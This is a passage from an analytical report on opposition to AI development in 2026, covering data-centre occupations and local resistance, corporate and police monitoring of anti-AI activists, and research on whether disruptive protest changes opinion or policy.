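It is unclear whether the occupation delayed construction by even a day. Geef Tegengas said it had halted the work, in a statement carried by Blik op Nieuws' *Honderden activisten bezetten bouwplaats datacenter Amsterdam*. Metro reported that nobody was working on the site that Friday but gave no reason. The builder may have sent its workers home beforehand, since campaigners had advertised the protests. Pure Data Centres asked the activists to leave safely and discuss their concerns. Microsoft said it respected peaceful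 protest but did not condone unlawful or dangerous acts.

AI was only one of the group's grievances, and possibly a recent one. Its statement accused Microsoft of contributing to fascism, climate destruction and genocide, partly by storing data for the Israeli military and the US immigration agency ICE. In August 2025 the group had blocked another Microsoft data centre, near Middenmeer, over surveillance data on Palestinians. Common Dreams' *Protesters Target Dutch Microsoft Data Center for 'Genocidal Collaboration' With IDF* (2025) reports demands there that Microsoft delete the data and that employees stop work, but none for limits on AI.

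### Were the targets frontier AI projects?

None of the four main events took place anywhere known to train a frontier model.

| Event | Damage | Police and courts | Frontier AI project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in Amsterdam, July | Effect of the liquid unknown | No known arrests | Unclear; Microsoft develops AI but also sells ordinary cloud services |
| OpenAI lobby in Washington, August | None reported | 13 arrests | No, but the company builds frontier AI |
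| Mila in Montreal, September | Broken windows, graffiti | One arrest; released without conditions | No; research institute |
| Data centre in Amsterdam, November | Cut fence, graffiti | 150–200 arrests | Unclear, as in July |

In its reported responses, Microsoft has not said what the Amsterdam computers will do. Cloud data centres run websites, email and company records as well as AI, and even Geef Tegengas accepts that they serve hospitals. Amsterdam is crowded and has little spare electricity, so it is an unlikely place to train the largest models. Microsoft could still use the site to run trained models for customers, which would make it part of the AI business but not a frontier project.

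The most important sites for frontier AI are much bigger and mostly in the United States. In October, developers began work on a 720-megawatt building in West Virginia for Anthropic and a 461-megawatt one in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). At sites like these, the main obstacle for developers has been lawful opposition from nearby residents.

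### What local opposition has delayed

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, has tracked this opposition in the United States since 2023. In its latest quarterly figures, for April to June 2026, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that were blocked or delayed. These were more than half of the large projects it began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. The Amsterdam project, by comparison, is worth a little over $1 billion, and the occupation delayed it by about a day at most.

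Most of these opponents write letters, sign petitions and speak at public meetings, unlike whoever shot at the councilman's door in Indianapolis. Some go to court or campaign against the officials who approve the projects. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers May 2024 to March 2025, gives several examples:

- In Peculiar, Missouri, the town removed data centres from its zoning rules after residents objected, which ended a $1.5 billion project.
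- In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it.
- In Warrenton, Virginia, voters removed every council member who had supported a data centre for Amazon.

These campaigns had an advantage over Geef Tegengas because they began while a local authority could still refuse permission. A refusal binds the developer for as long as it stands, whereas police can end an occupation by clearing the site. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Residents worried mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and property values.

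State legislators introduced more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and proposals for a statewide moratorium appeared in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing a moratorium.

Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 in its next report, according to Fortune (2026). The count reached 843 by the second quarter. Part of the increase probably came from a more thorough search, since the count doubled in three months and then barely grew.

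### Why "blocked or delayed" overstates the effect of protest

Data Center Watch builds its totals from local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. It calls a project "blocked" if the authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. A project is "delayed" if something has disrupted its timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. The disruption can come from a lawsuit or public pressure, but also from a long regulatory review.

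Data Center Watch's totals include a project's whole announced value, even if the delay lasts only a few months and nobody loses that money. A project can remain on the list after winning approval, as a $3 billion data centre in Powhatan County, Virginia, did in the first report. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes something similar nearby, the group treats the new proposal as separate, so the old one still counts as blocked.

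That last rule made a large difference to the first report. Its $64 billion total included $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. One $14 billion project near Phoenix, by the developer Tract, made up more than three-quarters of the blocked value. Tract withdrew it in May 2024, then announced a similar project in the area three months later with the mayor's support. Residents had moved the project, but most of the investment the report counted as blocked may still go ahead.

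Relae keeps a separate, narrower count of projects that have stopped. It counted 16 in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the planned investment at $64 billion, apparently from the same count. Data Center Watch's first total was also $64 billion, but it covers different projects in a different period. Johnson gives the total since 2024 as $271 million, which is probably an error for $271 billion.

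Neither count can show what would have happened without the opposition. Data Center Watch warns that electricity supply, regulation, incentives and the market also affect each project, and that blaming opposition alone is too simple. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50% of the 140 projects due that year would miss their dates because of power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction. A developer who cannot get a grid connection has little reason to contest local opposition, and may withdraw and blame it.

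Data center construction in the United States continued at a near-record pace. Developers started work on 8.4 gigawatts of capacity between July and September, according to Cleanview, which tracks building sites by satellite. That was 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-busiest month on record. In November about 58 gigawatts were under construction, compared with 65 gigawatts already operating.

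Elections may slow data-centre construction more than any occupation has. After the November midterms, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause on data centres. Those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity, by Cleanview's count, though most of the pledges would affect only projects where construction has not started.

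## How companies and governments monitor the activists

To prevent violence, companies and police in the United States are now trying to find a few dangerous people among a very large number of ordinary critics of AI development. This is hard because a resident who speaks against a data centre at a public meeting may hold the same opinion about data centres as the person who shot at a councilman's door in Indianapolis. Most public information about the methods companies and police use comes from job advertisements, a podcast and leaked documents.

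### Anthropic's security team

On 9 September 2026, Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect*, a left-leaning magazine, that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. He called its approach "pre-crime", a term from a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed.

One of his main documents was an August advertisement for an "enterprise intelligence specialist", with a salary of $180,000 to $230,000. The specialist would "identify, assess, track, and investigate global threats", and the advertisement listed "activism" among these threats, alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states. Anthropic's June advertisement for a team leader, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, has almost the same list. The leader would manage analysts and outside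 suppliers, brief executives on global risks, and deal with police and governments. The June advertisement does not mention opponents of AI. It also does not define activism, so the term could cover anything from a permitted march that closed a street to a plan to smash windows.

A separate team deals with individuals who might endanger staff. Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist* sought someone to search social media and the dark web (sites reachable only with special software), investigate "persons of interest" and build relationships with police. This job advertisement was online by November 2025, five months before the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Candidates needed experience with a standard method for judging the risk of workplace violence. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, requires analysts to weigh patterns of concerning behaviour,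 signs of escalation towards violence, and mitigating factors. These criteria don't include political opinions, so this part of the work looks like ordinary threat assessment.

Boguslaw also drew on a 2025 podcast in which two Anthropic security managers talked to the head of Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about risks. One of them, Keon Ellison, recalled that Samdesk had given Anthropic about an hour's warning that a protest would start earlier than planned. Anthropic changed a visiting executive's route and used a hotel's service entrance. This is weak evidence that Anthropic tracks its opponents, because nothing Boguslaw quotes from Ellison indicates that the protest was about AI.

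Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw before publication. Afterwards it rejected his headline and framing, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Anthropic nella bufera*. The company said it was not building a predictive system to watch activists and had never claimed to be. It described the team as a normal physical security team that monitors activism as one of many risks in order to protect employees.

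The advertisements mostly support this answer, but one part of it is hard to reconcile with the podcast, in which an Anthropic security manager said the goal was "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management". He was talking about threats, not activists, but the company has little basis for saying that a journalist introduced the idea of prediction.

### The man who told Claude about a rifle

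Anthropic also finds possible threats in people's conversations with its chatbot, Claude. On 14 August a man told Claude that he had just bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei in his sights, according to Clubic's *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*. Anthropic reported this to the San Francisco police five days later, but an employee cited internal policy and refused to show officers the full messages. Police did not arrest the man, who told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* dates Anthropic's report to the police to 2025.

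Boguslaw objects that Anthropic reported someone for speech and then withheld the evidence. Almost any security team would report a man who claimed to have a new rifle and a named target, so the objection to the report itself is weak. Withholding the evidence is harder to defend. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic told police the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", and officers could not check that against what he had written.

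Refusing to hand over messages without a warrant usually protects users. But Anthropic had already given police its own alarming account, so its refusal also kept them from seeing anything that might have made the man look less dangerous. US law lets online services share messages voluntarily in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Anthropic could have shown police the relevant passage if it thought this was such an emergency. If it didn't think so, its description was too strong.

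### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI used subpoenas to seek information about its critics during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring. NBC News reported in October 2025 that the company's lawyers had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. In a US civil case, a lawyer can subpoena documents and testimony without first asking a judge.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home in August 2025, while he and his wife were having dinner. OpenAI wanted Encode's communications about Musk and its documents on SB 53, which was then still a bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that OpenAI asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

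Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that several groups had begun campaigning against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. The company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating the opposition. Both groups denied taking his money.

Kwon's explanation justifies questions about Musk but does not explain the demand for documents on SB 53, which had no obvious connection to the lawsuit. The request for the Midas Project's contacts was potentially more harmful, because a list of former employees who had talked to a watchdog would discourage others from talking. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

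Encode sent written objections and refused to hand over its private communications. Calvin said OpenAI never replied, and no court is known to have ordered Encode to comply. The bill became law that September. Even so, a small nonprofit has to find a lawyer to answer such demands, and Johnston said the dispute also made it hard for his group to get insurance.

### Spending on executives' safety

Listed companies in the United States must disclose what they spend on their top executives' personal security. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, reported about $8.3 million for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in 2024, up from $6.8 million the year before. Meta gave Mark Zuckerberg $14 million that year for his family's security, on top of what it spent directly on security at his homes and during personal travel. Private companies don't have to publish such figures, and neither OpenAI nor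 Anthropic is known to have done so.

These sums do not measure the danger from opponents of AI. They predate the attacks of 2026, and Meta was already giving Zuckerberg $10 million a year in 2018, when people were angry with him about other things. Much of the everyday protection comes from guards, who earn far less than intelligence analysts. A guard stopped the man in Anthropic's lobby in April 2026. In early September, guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's sites authorised a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour, Boguslaw reports.

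### Police bulletins on "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026, WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Hatred Grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. In one report, New York's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau warned that within five years AI could fuel "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED did not find the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in the FBI's or the department's public guides to extremism.

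The New York forecast describes protest as an early stage of violence. There is little evidence for this so far, since neither of the two attacks that McCabe counted is known to have grown out of a demonstration. Police elsewhere have paid attention even to online jokes and images. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes According to Internal Alert* describes a confidential alert about them.

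Gizmodo connects these reports to National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which President Trump signed in September 2025, and argues that his administration wants to brand opponents of AI as terrorists. The memorandum lists anti-Americanism and anti-capitalism among the beliefs behind political violence and directs the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate such violence. It does not mention AI and cannot make an opinion a crime, but an investigator who treats anti-capitalism as a warning sign would easily find it in the Young Democratic Socialists of America, who helped train students before the peaceful occupation of OpenAI's Washington lobby.

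Police already monitor opponents of Flock's licence-plate cameras. Vandals have destroyed many of the cameras, so police have crimes to investigate. But the police briefings described in 404 Media's *The Government Is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* also warn of a "National Week of Action" that consisted mainly of public meetings and protests.

No government is known to have banned an anti-AI group as a terrorist organisation. Such a ban can lead to mass arrests of a group's supporters. Britain banned Palestine Action in July 2025, after activists damaged military aircraft, and police then arrested more than 2,000 people, most of them for holding signs that supported the group. The High Court ruled the ban unlawful in February 2026 but left it in force while the government appealed.

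### Legal limits

The US Constitution protects speech in favour of lawbreaking, unless the speaker means to cause immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. It does not protect serious threats. The government can investigate people more easily than it can punish them. FBI rules forbid agents to investigate anyone solely for protected speech, but let them open a preliminary "assessment" without evidence of a particular crime.

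Police files on individuals are subject to tighter rules. Police databases that receive federal money may hold intelligence on a person only if there is reasonable suspicion of a crime, and police must review or delete each entry within five years. New York's police also work under the *Handschu* rules, named after a lawsuit that activists brought in 1971. These require some sign of unlawful activity before police investigate political activity, and since 2017 a civilian lawyer has sat on the committee that reviews such cases. Neither set of rules prevents a police bureau from writing a general forecast about protest.

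The US Constitution doesn't restrict private companies in this way, so Anthropic may read an activist's public posts and keep a file on them. European data protection law gives political opinions extra protection, except those that people have clearly made public themselves.

### Britain's undercover police

From 1968 to 2008 a secret London police unit, the Special Demonstration Squad, sent officers to live among political activists for years at a time. Together with a later national unit, it spied on more than 1,000 groups. Some officers used the names of dead children, and some deceived women into long relationships. The government set up a public inquiry in 2015.

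Mark Kennedy, an undercover police officer, spent seven years among environmental campaigners. In 2009 he secretly recorded a meeting of activists who planned to occupy a coal-fired power station. Prosecutors never gave the defence the recordings, which would have helped its case, and in 2011 the Court of Appeal quashed 20 convictions. In 2021 a tribunal ruled that the police had violated the human rights of Kate Wilson, one of the women he deceived, including her right to freedom of expression.

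The inquiry's chairman, John Mitting, published an interim report in 2023 on the years up to 1982. He found that only three of the groups were legitimate targets for undercover policing of any kind, and that the squad would have closed quickly if the public had known its methods.

The squad's original task, finding out about violent demonstrations in advance, was reasonable. But any group might hold a disorderly protest one day, so the task had no natural end, and secrecy kept outsiders from stopping it. The New York bureau's forecast could justify watching AI's opponents in the same open-ended way. There is no public evidence that police or companies have placed anyone undercover in an anti-AI group, and reading public posts is far less intrusive than doing so.

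### Safety at work and freedom to criticise

The companies have a strong case for some monitoring. Their employees have faced threats, as Ellis and colleagues documented, and since 2024 California has required most employers to have a written plan for preventing workplace violence. A company that ignored a warning could also be sued, a point that Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, made about threats typed into a chatbot, according to Common Dreams. He added that as AI companies become more hated, they will feel more pressure to report people whom the police should not be pursuing.

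When attackers are rare, it is hard to find them without also flagging many harmless people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people post hostile remarks about AI executives and that five of them will attempt an attack. A method that catches 80% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag four attackers and about 1,000 harmless people. Each of those 1,000 people might end up in a file or get a visit from the police because of an angry post.

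Critics who know they are being monitored may keep quiet. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the public learned of mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013, although reading the articles was legal. Silence would also harm the companies' security. When Sam Kirchner disappeared in November 2025, fellow members of Stop AI warned the laboratories. Activists who expect to become suspects themselves have less reason to give such warnings.

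### Separating threat assessment from political surveillance

Anthropic already draws a line of this kind for its customers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists systems "built to identify and monitor dissidents" among the misuses of Claude. One platform that a consultant built with Claude in Mali covered 25 million SIM cards without systematic control by a court, Clubic reports. A corporate security team that reads public posts is nowhere near that, but the same questions about scope and control apply to it. Four tests would help to tell protection from political surveillance:

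- **A specific threat.** A file on a person should begin with something that points to violence, such as a threat, a weapon or a visit to someone's home. Membership of PauseAI would not be enough.
- **A narrow scope.** A team that needs to know when a march will block a street doesn't need the marchers' names.
- **Deletion.** Records of actual incidents have to be kept for years under California law, but a company can delete its file on someone who turns out to be harmless.
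- **Outside review.** Somebody who does not work for the security team should be able to read the files and order changes.

The known cases vary in how well they meet these tests. The table leaves out deletion because none of the companies or police forces has published how long it keeps the records.

| Practice | Specific threat | Narrow scope | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on the Claude user | Yes | Yes, one person | Weak; police could not see the full messages |
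| Samdesk's protest alert | No sign of one | Yes, one event | None known |
| "Activism" in Anthropic's advertisements | No | No | None mentioned |
| OpenAI's subpoenas | No, a suspicion about funding | No | Yes, recipients could object in court |
| New York's forecast | No | No | Only if it leads to an investigation |
| Briefings on Flock's critics | For vandalism, not for meetings | No | None known |

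Anthropic could settle much of the argument about its own team, without helping an attacker, by publishing its definition of "activism", its rules for opening and deleting a file, and the number of people it reports to police each year. In August Amodei called the public's hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", and people who protest outside his offices have to take the company's word that it isn't keeping files on them.

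## Whether disruptive protest changes opinion or policy

Research on whether disruptive protest changes opinion or policy has mainly covered protests about the climate, civil rights and animals. The results appear to conflict, partly because the studies measured different things. A protest can change what people think of the protesters, more moderate groups, the cause or a particular law, and it can improve opinion of one while harming opinion of another.

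### Support for the protesters and their cause

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments for *The activist's dilemma*, with 3,399 participants in total according to the psychology site Psyciencia. Some participants read about moderate protests and others about extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. Those who read about extreme actions supported the movement less. In the later experiments, Feinberg and colleagues traced this lower support to people thinking the actions immoral, feeling less connection with the protesters and so identifying less with their movement.

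In five of the six experiments, the extreme actions also reduced support for the cause itself. This is the most serious result for activists, but several later experiments did not find the same effect. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and the other with a politically representative sample of 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful climate rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The blockade alienated people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action.

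*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) isolated the effect of blocking a road in a German experiment. In June 2023 the researchers gave about 1,700 people an invented news report of a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park beside the ministry, and in another they blocked the street next to it. Average approval of the park protest was 8.0 on a scale from 1 to 11, and approval of the blockade was lower. Support for the protesters' demands hardly changed. In a third version a driver attacked the people blocking the road, but this won them no extra sympathy. The participants were volunteers, two-thirds of them men, and their high approval of the park protest suggests that many already sympathised, so a hostile public might have reacted differently.

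### Whether radicals help moderates

Even an unpopular group might help its more moderate allies. The "radical flank effect" is the effect that a movement's radical groups have on support for its moderate ones. It could be positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative if people blame them for what the radicals do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, found that radical groups increased support for moderate ones in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the second experiment, people first read about a group that either held marches or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Everyone then read about a peaceful climate group. Support for the peaceful group was 73.2 out of 100 among people who had read about the stone-throwers and 69.3 among those who had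 read about the marches. The first experiment, on animal rights, gave a similar result.

The peaceful group's gain in support was small in both experiments, about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group by about four times as much as they raised it for the peaceful group. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge made a favourable comparison more likely.

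The researchers also varied the radical group's demands. Calling for an end to all fossil fuels within a year, instead of a phase-out over 15 years, did not significantly increase support for the peaceful climate group. If this also holds for AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban would not by itself make PauseAI's temporary pause look moderate, though Stop AI's blockades might.

The best-known test outside a laboratory took place in November 2022, when Just Stop Oil supporters spent a week climbing onto gantries above the M25, London's orbital motorway. Social Change Lab, a research group that knew the dates in advance, had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024.

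A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and may explain much of this rise. The stronger evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth most. But this effect was small. The published averages show that awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and that each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplied together, these figures account for about 0.02 points of the total 0.06-point rise in support.

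People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil did not become more supportive of climate policies. If anything, they became slightly less supportive, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Friends of the Earth may therefore have gained supporters without making any law more likely to pass.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the audience. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues tested this effect with 485 people reading about a campaign over sustainable food at a British university and 455 reading about an American campaign against fracking. Radical activists increased support for the moderates in the first experiment but only reduced support for themselves in the second. In the American experiment, people who sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics.

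Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They compared attitudes to Fridays for Future, which mostly organises authorised marches, with the amount of coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads. When Last Generation had received more coverage in the previous 30 days, articles portrayed Fridays for Future more favourably than otherwise expected. Comments on left-leaning sites were also more favourable, but those on right-leaning sites became more hostile. The benefit did not last. People who comment on news sites are hardly typical voters, but the study draws on years of real news coverage, which no single experiment can do.

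### Votes, laws and governments

Most activists value public opinion as a way to change the law, and studies of votes come closer to measuring legal change. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) examined protests led by Black Americans between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5%. Nonviolent protest also put civil rights on the national agenda. The share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963.

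Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. Wasow told Science News in *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism* that researchers can't assign riots to places at random, so he used differences in rainfall instead. After the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, violent protests broke out across the country, but rain kept people indoors in some places. Comparing wet and dry places shows the effect of the violence if April's rain could affect November's vote only by preventing protests. Wasow estimates that the violence moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and decided the 1968 election for Richard Nixon. The wide range is a reason for caution, and neighbouring counties are not fully independent tests because they share the same weather.

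Activists most often cite *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. Stop AI draws on this research for its target of getting 3.5% of the population to participate, which would be about 12 million people in the United States.

Critics dispute how Chenoweth and Stephan classified campaigns. They counted a campaign as nonviolent if it relied mainly on nonviolent methods, even if some supporters rioted or threw stones. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied this unarmed violence separately in 2018 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries. The data also included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so small peaceful efforts that failed early may be missing. The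 criticism weakens the claim that strict nonviolence wins, but does little to support armed attacks, which still have the worse record.

A larger problem with applying the comparison to opponents of AI is that Chenoweth and Stephan studied attempts to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. A dictator can fall when soldiers refuse orders, but a campaign to restrict a technology in a democracy needs legislators to pass a law and officials to enforce it.

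Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes a study of 25 issues in Belgium which found that large protests made new laws more likely, though widespread concern could have produced both the protests and the laws. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes a study of the environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States between 1977 and 1995. That study found that protest rarely changed policy unless the public already agreed and the movement had political allies.

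### Why the results differ

Each research method answers a different question:

| Method | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | Simpson and colleagues | Whether reading about a protest changes people's answers | Usually invented groups and a single reading; measures attitudes, not laws |
| Surveys before and after a protest | Social Change Lab | How opinion changed around a real event | Other news in the same week |
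| Natural experiment | Wasow | The effect on votes | Depends on rain having no other effect on the vote |
| Comparison of campaigns | Chenoweth and Stephan | Which kinds of campaign have won more often | Disputed classification; peaceful campaigns may have had easier opponents |

Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies find more harm because they record people's first reaction to an unfamiliar group, whereas the public gets used to real protesters over months. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, since the experiments by Nylund's team and by Joly and colleagues also recorded immediate reactions and found no loss of support for the cause.

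Harm to bystanders probably affects how people respond to a protest. Extinction Rebellion once stopped trains at rush hour in a mainly working-class part of London, and videos showed angry passengers dragging protesters off a train. An article in Waging Nonviolence argued that this made climate activists look privileged. Social Change Lab found no sign that Just Stop Oil reduced support for climate policy when it was blocking oil depots in April 2022, and only a weak, uncertain sign that it did so after it blocked the motorway. This difference suggests that people may mind a blockade less when it obstructs the industry the protesters object to, though two campaigns can't prove it.

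Moderates also need to be visibly separate from radicals to benefit from the comparison. Most British adults could distinguish Friends of the Earth from Just Stop Oil. When the public can't tell moderates from radicals, opponents can more easily blame the whole movement for its most extreme members.

The last factor is how familiar the public already is with the issue. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) found that German protests raised concern about the climate most when the public was not yet widely aware of the consequences. It found no significant evidence that confrontational protests reduced concern. Most people in Britain were already worried about the climate by the time Just Stop Oil appeared, so a protest had much less room to raise concern.

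### Opinion on AI

None of these studies was about AI. Public opinion on AI was already changing before the first blockade. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. By then, millions of people had tried ChatGPT, and leading scientists and executives had publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. PauseAI had held only a few small demonstrations, and Stop AI did not yet exist.

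Pew found general concern about AI at 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025, after Stop AI's first four blockades, so the protests had no visible effect on it. This is a weak test, because the question combines worries about jobs, privacy and extinction, and most of those surveyed had probably never heard of Stop AI. By contrast, about nine in ten British adults in Social Change Lab's survey had heard of Just Stop Oil. PauseAI is also too small for many Americans to have compared it favourably with a more radical group.

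The violence of April 2026 received far more attention than any blockade, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other news. A survey of the same people shortly before and after the attack on Sam Altman's home could have measured an immediate change. By autumn, any effect would have been mixed with those of the July break-in at Hugging Face, the growth of AI companies and the arguments over data centres. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence and Gallup's on data centres each measured opinion only once, so neither can show whether protest or violence changed anyone's mind.

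Some indirect evidence suggests that the attacks did not cripple peaceful opposition. The number of local groups opposing data centres held steady after the Indianapolis shooting, and in November voters still elected governors who had promised to pause construction. The shooting may still have hurt the cause, since opposition might have grown more without the violence.

A December 2024 Emerson College poll about the murder of health insurance executive Brian Thompson suggests how many people might approve of an attack on another executive. About 17% of American voters called the killer's actions acceptable and 68% called them unacceptable. Among voters under 30, the two shares were almost equal. That subgroup was small, and many people had personal grievances against health insurers, so the figures don't transfer directly to AI. But they suggest that an attacker could find approval online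 while appalling most of the public.

### Testing a claimed victory

Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying it had won its demand for a ban on new oil and gas licences. Stop AI relies on the same claim, so the claim deserves closer scrutiny than most.

Just Stop Oil did not win by converting the public. In July 2023 Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people, of whom 83% had heard of the group. Only 17 respondents could say roughly what it wanted, and many of the others thought it wanted to end all use of oil at once. In a separate YouGov survey, 16% viewed the group favourably. More people supported the ban than opposed it in May 2023, but by July, during the group's most active summer, opponents outnumbered supporters. Support had recovered by February 2025. Conservative voters accounted for most of the temporary change, and Berglund and colleagues think the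 Conservative Party's arguments about energy security influenced these voters more than the protests did.

The stronger argument is that Just Stop Oil forced politicians to discuss oil and gas licences. British newspapers published 106 articles mentioning these licences in March 2023 and 1,304 in August, and the increase followed a surge in coverage of the group. But the government announced new licences at the end of July, which would have increased coverage of the issue anyway.

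The timing is also a reason not to give Just Stop Oil most of the credit. In 2021 the International Energy Agency concluded that a path to net zero emissions needed no new oil and gas fields, and Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, opposed developing Cambo, a North Sea oil field. Just Stop Oil began its campaign in 2022. Labour then adopted the ban, won the 2024 election and kept the policy. The protests may have made it harder for Labour to retreat, but nobody can tell what the party would have done without them.

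Just Stop Oil had a clearer effect on the law of protest. Ministers cited the group when they gave the police and courts more power, and police used the new laws mainly against its supporters. In 2023 only 29% of people surveyed wanted prison for nonviolent protesters who blocked a road, but in a survey the following year a majority approved of the long sentences that Just Stop Oil activists had received. The group seems to have been easier to punish because it was well known and disliked.

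AI campaigners would find it even harder to claim credit for the companies' concessions of August and September 2026, when OpenAI asked for a tougher California law and both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to admit independent evaluators. By then, protesters had been blocking OpenAI's doors for almost two years without winning anything similar. The concessions came within about two months of the break-in at Hugging Face, and many of the laboratories' researchers had signed a public letter of warning.

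The incident and the researchers' letter explain the companies' measures better than the blockades do. Both gave the companies direct evidence of a problem, and a company depends far more on its researchers than on protesters. The companies also chose measures that might make frontier development safer, whereas Stop AI wants to end it. Protest may still have helped by making AI safety a more prominent political issue, but there is no good way to measure this.

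### Lessons for blockades, sabotage and violence

A group that blockades something will probably become unpopular, and if the blockade helps anyone, it will probably be someone else. The group has a better chance if it inconveniences the people responsible for what it opposes. The students who occupied OpenAI's lobbying office chose a good target by that standard. A simple demand also helps. Stop AI's name states a clear one, but the group's proposal contains so many others that a hostile journalist could build a story around almost any of them.

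The radical flank effect is a poor reason for PauseAI to welcome blockades. The measured gains are small and went to moderate groups that people could clearly tell apart from the radicals. Stop AI grew out of PauseAI, so the two are easy to confuse. PauseAI's strict rules and public criticism of lawbreaking may therefore be useful for distinguishing it from Stop AI, even if a blockade wins it some sympathy.

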